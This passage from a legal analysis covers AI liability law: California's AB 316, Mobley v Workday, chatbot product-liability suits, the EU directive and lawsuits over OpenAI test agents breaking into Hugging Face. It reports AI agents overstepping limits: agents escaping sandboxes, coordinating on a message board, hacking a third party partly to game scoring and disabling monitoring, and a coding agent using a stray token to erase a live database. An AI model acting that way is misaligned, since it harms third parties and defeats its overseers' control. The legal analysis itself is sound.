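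Subdivision (b) also overlaps with the ordinary law of causation. A defendant sometimes escapes liability because another person's independent and unforeseeable act intervened between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A company might argue that its AI system's choice was such an act. Under the best reading of the statute, the company can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something other than the AI caused it, but it cannot treat the AI's own choice as the intervening act.

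The statute changes less than its subject suggests. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defense. It cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried, and repeated the misattributed quotation. The committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill but wanted the state to go further, conceded that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. If the company in the example shows that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the damage, the stranger still bears the loss.

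The law does have some value as a precaution. It spares the parties an expensive argument about machine autonomy in every new case, and it stops companies from using the threat of that argument to push injured people into low settlements.

### A tool that does what it is told

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position without a new statute. On September 25, 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose". He sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they caused. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes his main argument: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

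Ferguson also said that reviewers had examined the audit trails of systems that some companies described as acting beyond human control, and found the systems carrying out instructions that someone had given them (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*). He was speaking at a conference and his remarks had no legal force, but they carried some weight because the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, in part over the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.

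Two years earlier, as a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson had dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, an AI company whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalize a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC canceled the settlement order after he became chair. His two positions are consistent because both place responsibility on whoever uses the tool. Rytr's customers wrote the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. By the same logic, a business that deploys an AI agent would be responsible for its own staff's instructions, as Hennis points out.

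Ferguson's argument depends on the words "and the tool does it". An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, is a better test. In late April 2026, a coding agent was working there in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. The agent found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage volume that held the company's live database.

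Nobody had told the AI system to do that. A hammer can break or slip, but it cannot find a key in another room and open a door with it.

One could defend Ferguson's argument by describing the instruction broadly, but then the audit trail would support Ferguson almost every time. If the agent's task was to get the software working, deleting the volume was a disastrous way of carrying it out, and the audit trail would show an agent following instructions. Nearly any harmful act is likewise a step toward some assigned task, so the audit trail would not help a court distinguish a user who gave a reckless order from one who gave a sensible order and got an absurd result.

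The other way is to accept that the tool malfunctioned. On DeMott's view of faulty instruments, the deletion still counts as the user's act, but a third party harmed by it usually has to prove that someone was careless. That directs attention to the human decisions to leave a powerful token in a file the agent could read and to let that token delete live data without a further check. As Brinsa points out, calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to do damage. Regulators took a similar approach to Knight Capital, penalizing it for poor controls over its software rather than for its instructions to the software.

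So Ferguson is right to reject the rogue machine as an excuse, but his reason covers only the easy cases, in which an AI agent does what its user asked and the instruction shows who is responsible. When the agent does something else, a court has to ask who gave it access, who could have limited or stopped it, and whether the product was defective. At PocketOS, the answers could involve the company itself, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and the cloud provider. Each could blame the others, and section 1714.46 would allow it.

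Logs are important evidence in such disputes, and the companies involved usually hold them. Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's remarks that businesses will need records of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. An injured person outside those companies would need a way to obtain the records, and a regulator's speech does not provide one.

Schneier reaches a similar result with the opposite label. He thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies could avoid liability by replacing employees with software. His concern about incentives is sound, but calling the system an agent could also help the company, since agency law allows a principal to argue that an agent exceeded its authority.

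### When the software company is the agent

In an American employment case, a court applied the word "agent" to an AI company, not to its software, and this made the company easier to sue.

Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications, including tools that score and rank candidates. Derek Mobley sued it in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, he alleged a 100% rejection rate.

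Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. This created a possible loophole in which an employer could say that the software had rejected the candidate, and Workday could say that it had only supplied the software.

Mobley argued that the statutes covered Workday either as an employment agency or as an agent of employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected the first argument in July 2024 because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She accepted the second because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported this argument.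 Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that Lin ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

Lin's ruling fits traditional agency law better than Schneier's proposal does. Workday is a legal person, so it can agree to act for an employer, owe duties and pay damages. The software remains a tool, and its output counts as Workday's conduct. A rejected applicant can therefore sue Workday over a decision that the software appears to have made.

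In a contract dispute, a court normally asks whether someone was an agent in order to bind the principal, but in *Mobley* the court asked whether the agent itself was liable. This approach let applicants sue the one company whose software many employers used, instead of suing each employer separately with little idea of how it had screened them.

Mobley did not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because his surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if it appears neutral. A plaintiff making such a claim can use statistics about a program's output and does not have to find a human state of mind behind it, which was so difficult in *Quoine*.

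In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which lets other applicants join the same case. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's) describes the proposed group as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and had been "denied employment recommendations". Lin reasoned that Workday's use of AI to score and screen applicants could amount to a unified policy affecting all of them. Without the agent ruling, such a policy could not have been attributed to a single defendant.

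In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, citing decisions by two appeals courts elsewhere in the country. HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed. Also in January, the judge suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed further claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on whether its customers were liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, to reject this argument. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. Because the plaintiffs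 had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, the state's law could protect applicants who lived elsewhere. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software had used signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability.

Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own job candidates. Both went beyond the changes she had permitted the plaintiffs to make. The order settled which claims could go forward but did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

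The agent theory depends on delegation, which limits how far it extends to other software companies. An employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet makes its own choices, so the spreadsheet's publisher would not be its agent. The claim against Workday rests on the allegation that employers handed over part of the decision. A developer that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is using it to choose between job candidates, and would have a much stronger argument that it never agreed to act for that customer.

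## Is an AI system a product, and what does that change?

Derek Mobley could rely on discrimination statutes, but most people harmed by software have to bring an ordinary injury claim against the company that supplied it. What they must prove can depend on whether the software is a product or a service. A company that sells a defective ladder can be liable to a customer who falls, even if the company was careful. A ski school, which provides a service, normally owes an injured customer compensation only if the customer proves that the school was careless.

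American courts developed strict liability for products in the 1960s. They reasoned that a manufacturer could insure against accidents and spread the cost over its customers, whereas an injured person could rarely find out what had gone wrong in the factory. That reasoning partly fits a chatbot, because its developer offers the same system to millions of people who cannot inspect it. But a chatbot usually runs on the developer's computers and writes a new answer for each user, which makes it look more like a service.

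Winning the argument about the label does not win the case, because the plaintiff must still prove that a defect caused the harm.

### What counts as a defect

American law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** One item departs from its own design, such as an elevator cable with a flaw that the rest of the batch does not have. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
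- **Design defect:** The maker built the item as planned, but the plan itself is unreasonably dangerous.
- **Failure to warn:** The maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Copies of a program are identical, so manufacturing defects are rare in software, although a corrupted update might qualify. A plaintiff could argue that a language model's wrong answer is also a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the developer intended. But a model that gives wrong answers at a fairly steady rate is working as built, so a court would more naturally examine its design.

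Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design fails if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it fails if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually depends on whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

States use different tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-utility test. Under risk-utility, plaintiffs must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California later limited the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Florida's Supreme Court favored the consumer-expectation test in 2015 and did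 not require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design existed.

### Is a spending cap worth its cost?

The following example of the risk-utility test uses invented numbers. A company sells an AI agent that orders heating oil for 100,000 homes and places 500,000 orders a year. One order in 50,000 is so large that the oil overflows the tank and does $60,000 of damage to the house. That amounts to ten spills and $600,000 of damage a year. The company could add either of two safeguards:

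- **Spending cap:** The program blocks any order that costs more than twice the household's usual bill. The cap costs $50,000 a year to run. It also delays 1,000 legitimate orders, at a cost of $20 each. It prevents nine spills out of ten.
- **Confirmation step:** The householder must approve every order. This costs $50,000 a year to run, plus 50 cents of the householder's time per order. It prevents only seven spills out of ten, because people approve orders without reading them.

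| Change to the design | Yearly cost | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cap | $70,000 | $540,000 | $470,000 |
| Add the confirmation step | $300,000 | $420,000 | $120,000 |
| Add the confirmation step to a program that already has the cap | $300,000 | $42,000 | −$258,000 |

An agent with neither a cap nor a confirmation step is probably defective, since the cap costs far less than the damage it prevents. Once the company has added the cap, the missing confirmation step is not a defect, even for the one household a year whose tank still overflows.

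The result also depends on how often the agent fails. If only one order in a million caused a spill, the cap would prevent $27,000 of damage a year but still cost $70,000, so a householder with a flooded basement would lose the case. The same householder might win under the consumer-expectation test, because consumers don't expect an ordering program to buy more oil than the tank can hold.

A court deciding whether the company had been careless would weigh much the same costs and risks, so calling the agent a product changes less in design cases than "strict liability" suggests. It matters more in California, where the company has to justify its design. The company is also the party most likely to have records of how often the agent fails.

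This example uses physical damage because American product liability law usually leaves purely economic losses, such as a large oil bill, to contract law.

### The app was a product, but the ideas in it were not

The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

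On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the app had been built on Google's technology.

Conway's distinction resembles one that a federal appeals court drew in 1991, in a case about two people who needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia, then picking and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But a chatbot's design largely determines what it says, so its design and its words are harder to separate than a book's binding and its contents. If a developer trains a chatbot to agree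 with its users, and it agrees with a user's delusion, a plaintiff can argue that the agreeableness is a design feature, while the developer can argue that the conversation is a form of expression.

The company also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

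The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough for her case to continue. No jury considered whether the app was defective, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. Conway's reasoning may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

Courts had already split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, according to National Law Review, a California state judge held that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge declined to label whole platforms and examined each challenged function separately. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, since they have typically treated software as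 a service.

### The California cases against OpenAI

The largest group of American lawsuits on this question is in San Francisco, where Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases from several counties for joint handling on February 3, 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also put them on hold, so OpenAI could not challenge the complaints until a new judge took over. The proceeding is called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings.

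In their request to combine the cases, the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT encouraged psychological dependency by storing intimate details in its memory, acting like a human, agreeing excessively with users and constantly encouraging them to keep talking. One case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, concerns a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with the chatbot. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) shows that the parents rely on both design tests. They allege that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect, and they name safer alternatives, including ending conversations about self-harm and connecting users to real crisis help.

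Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the number of lawsuits had grown to 33, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The plaintiffs' accounts of what the chatbot did remain allegations.

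A federal court may separately decide whether an AI system is a product. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI there, alleging design defects and a failure to warn. His mother's estate is suing in state court, and OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused because the two overlap. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" on that point.

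### Florida and other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports ten claims, two of them for product liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists those two as strict liability for a design defect and strict liability for failure to warn.

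The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office shows how hard it is to classify an AI system as a product or a service. It repeatedly calls ChatGPT a product, but one paragraph says that chatbots "provide an online service to users". OpenAI's lawyers could quote that paragraph in their defense.

So far the reported rulings in Florida's case have concerned which court should hear it. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. That would go much further than damages for a defective product, which leave the seller free to keep selling if it can afford them.

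OpenAI is also defending three private lawsuits in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. A ruling for OpenAI would help it in the state's case but not settle that case, because Florida's own courts have final authority on Florida law.

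Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Laws against deceptive marketing generally cover services as well as goods, so these states could win even if ChatGPT is not a product. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

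### Europe's new rules

European Union legislation treats AI systems as products. The 1985 Product Liability Directive did not mention software, but its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes it. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or the customer uses them over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

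The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so two customers with similar AI systems may have different rights depending on when each system went on sale.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until the same date to pass them. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a country is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there would still have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows.

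A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, although the standard is what the public may reasonably expect, not what a particular buyer hoped for. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after the sale.

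The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. **Disclosure:** If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. **Presumption of a defect:** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.
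3. **Presumption of causation:** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. **Technical complexity:** If the injured person would still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, the court presumes it, provided the person shows that it is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the heating-oil example, a householder could demand the agent's order records. An order for ten times the tank's capacity also looks like an obvious malfunction, so the householder might not need to explain why the program placed it.

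Traditionally, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. That defense doesn't suit software that the manufacturer keeps changing after the sale. Under the new directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable if that behavior causes harm. If continued learning changes a system substantially, the changed system can count as newly placed on the market.

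Companies keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state removes it. A developer of AI agents would struggle to use this defense if researchers had already described the type of failure, even if the developer could not have predicted the particular accident.

The directive leaves unresolved the problem of ideas that Conway faced in *Garcia*. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would compare it to the newspaper. The injured person would reply that software produced the advice and that software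 is a product.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI systems carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against businesses that use AI systems carelessly therefore depend on each country's negligence law.

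### When an AI agent does something unwanted

Product liability works best when people agree on what the product is, but customers may use the same AI agent very differently. One may let it only read files, while another lets it delete them and so risks losing a database. A court has to decide which version of the agent to judge. The fairest starting point is the agent as the developer supplied it, including the default permissions and the settings that customers could foreseeably choose. The jury in *Benavides* took a similar view of Tesla, whose driver-assistance system could be used on roads it was not designed for.

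Customers also change the AI systems they buy by writing standing instructions, connecting other programs and sometimes retraining the model. Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable for the modified product as its manufacturer. Choosing among the developer's settings would probably not count as a substantial modification, but retraining a model until it ignores its safety limits might. In California, AB 316 prevents a developer from blaming the AI system's autonomy, but the developer can still blame the customer's changes.

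An unwanted act does not by itself prove a defect. An agent may delete the wrong file because the user described the task badly, or because even a well-designed agent occasionally makes mistakes. The consumer-expectation test is a poor guide here because, if everyone knows that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions, developers can defend themselves by arguing that consumers expect no better. Plaintiffs can use advertising to counter that argument. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning in its advertisements that the chatbot can make mistakes.

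The risk-utility test poses a different problem for plaintiffs, who may be unable to identify the part of the model that a better engineer would have designed differently. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative system makes the choices it does. But many safer designs, such as a spending cap or a backup, work even if nobody understands the model.

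Experts can also test such safeguards in a way they could not test the elevator that killed Walter Griffen. They can give an agent the same task a thousand times, with and without a confirmation step, and count the failures. Those counts would replace the invented numbers in the heating-oil example. But the experts would need access to the version of the model that caused the harm. Developers regularly retire old versions, so a court order to preserve the model could matter as much as an order to disclose documents.

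A business may be unable to recover its loss even if it proves that a product was defective. The EU directive compensates only human beings, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A European company in the position of PocketOS, whose coding agent erased its live database, could not recover its loss under the directive. It would have to rely on a promise in its contracts with the suppliers or prove that one of them had been negligent.

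## Who is liable when an AI agent does harm that nobody intended?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and Hugging Face had not bought them. Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Any claim has to rest on what OpenAI did, knew or told the public.

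### The attack and the warnings before it

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Agents that were stuck escaped the sandboxes and traded discoveries on an improvised message board. Some then entered Hugging Face's systems, gained administrator-level control over parts of them and copied a limited amount of private data.

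*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their results.

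Published figures for the incident's length differ because they cover different periods. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach gives four and a half days for the whole campaign, which began inside OpenAI's test. METR and Redwood studied the seven days from July 7 to 13, a period OpenAI had set, although related activity ran from May until July 19.

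The counts are also compatible. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events, and one agent could cause many of those.

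OpenAI's liability may depend on what its staff knew before the attack. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and made repairs.
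- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- **July 19 to 21:** A new alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and announced this the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the public evidence about them comes from OpenAI itself.

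### Did anyone intend to break in?

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Among other things, it punishes anyone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The Act's definition of a person includes companies, so OpenAI could in principle commit this offense. The argument that it did not has five steps:

1. The offense requires someone to have intended the unauthorized access.
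2. An AI agent is not a person, so nothing in its goals or reasoning can count as that intent.
3. A company can intend something only through the people who act for it.
4. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, wanted them to, or knew at the time that they were doing so.
5. Therefore nobody whose intent counts intended the access.

The second step excludes evidence that would be damning against a human hacker. The agents' recorded reasoning includes a remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", followed by a decision to continue.

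Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. He suggested taking any long report on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". In Ohm's view, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" containing a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Ohm's exercise shows how much depends on the label, but it does not prove that OpenAI committed a crime. Employees are persons, and their intent can be attributed to their employer, but American courts generally require that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. Employees who hacked a stranger to cheat on their employer's test might not meet that condition.

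Critics of the five-step argument have three main replies.

**OpenAI knew too much to claim ignorance.** Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance. He argues that a company that lets it happen again after several incidents is at least acting knowingly. By July 7, people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet and had taken over an internal system. The company could object that no one person knew all the facts, but the judges in *State Farm* did not let an insurer deny knowledge by keeping it in separate departments. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court likewise allowed a jury in a criminal case to add together what different employees knew.

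Prosecutors would have difficulty proving that OpenAI's staff knew enough to be guilty. Criminal law usually treats people as knowing that something will happen only if they are practically certain of it, and an earlier escape shows only that another is possible. Johnson describes a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must also be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. By OpenAI's account, its staff had no such knowledge about Hugging Face during the attack. But agents had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, and evidence that anyone noticed would make a prosecution much stronger.

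OpenAI may have been reckless, meaning that it consciously ignored a serious risk, when it resumed the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. But the Act accepts recklessness only for the damage, in a provision that covers a person who intentionally gains unauthorized access and then recklessly causes damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the unauthorized access was intentional.

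OpenAI chose to run the test, and Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) traces the incident to the company's decisions in building and testing the system. If the agents were tools, their access to Hugging Face was OpenAI's act, but that doesn't show that OpenAI intended it. When a gunman aims at one person and kills another, the law transfers his intent from the target to the victim. OpenAI aimed its agents at practice targets it was allowed to attack, so it had no criminal intent to transfer. In *Coscia*, prosecutors inferred a trader's purpose from the design of his program. By the same reasoning, the sandbox in OpenAI's test suggests that the company wanted its agents to stay inside it.

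Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the conduct plainly criminal if a human does it knowingly, but finds the question more complex when an AI agent does it. On the facts now public, Bailey has the better view of the July attack. Kajunju's argument will grow stronger with each new incident, particularly if a company repeats a test that has already led to a break-in.

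British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access an offense only if the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorized.

### California's case against OpenAI

A state can avoid the problem of intent by suing under civil laws that do not require it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on November 16, 2026, with his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

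Bonta also challenges OpenAI's account of how it learned that it had lost control. He writes that, by its own admission, OpenAI learned this only when Hugging Face informed it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face. A court may have to examine the messages between the two companies to decide which account is right, since that would help show how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

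One of Bonta's two legal theories is public nuisance, which covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include polluted air and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger. A court that followed this case might require proof that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, which is much easier to prove than that OpenAI knew particular agents were entering Hugging Face.

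Bonta will have more trouble showing that the public was in danger, since the agents broke into the systems of only a few organizations in July. He argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that similar attacks have since come to light, including some on foreign government databases with health information. A nuisance order is also meant to remove a continuing danger, so OpenAI can reply that it has fixed the problem. But Bonta alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had disabled monitoring.

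The other theory rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while breaking its own internal policies. To win on deception, he has to show that the promises were likely to mislead people. He does not have to show that OpenAI intended to mislead them, and the agents' goals are irrelevant.

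He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that he also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the sum could be enormous if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise.

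OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards. The stronger safeguards may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary. The comparison with other laboratories is a weaker defense. In *Mallor*, a maintenance company could not excuse its failure to test an elevator by showing that its whole industry skipped such tests. An escape is also easier to foresee if every laboratory knows that agents may escape.

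### LASST and the computer-access law

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI in the same court on September 29. Its case relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed.

The words about causing access help LASST because a company that releases an agent causes what the agent does, at least in the ordinary sense. LASST therefore need not prove that an employee typed the commands. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

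Neither provision removes the word "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI can answer that it knew about earlier escapes but not about this access. AB 316 does not prevent that answer, because denying knowledge is not the same as claiming that the AI system acted on its own. The law also refers to harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

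LASST's standing to sue is another weak point. Section 502 lets the owner of a computer or data claim compensation, so the obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST acted because Hugging Face had not, for "structural reasons". LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack.

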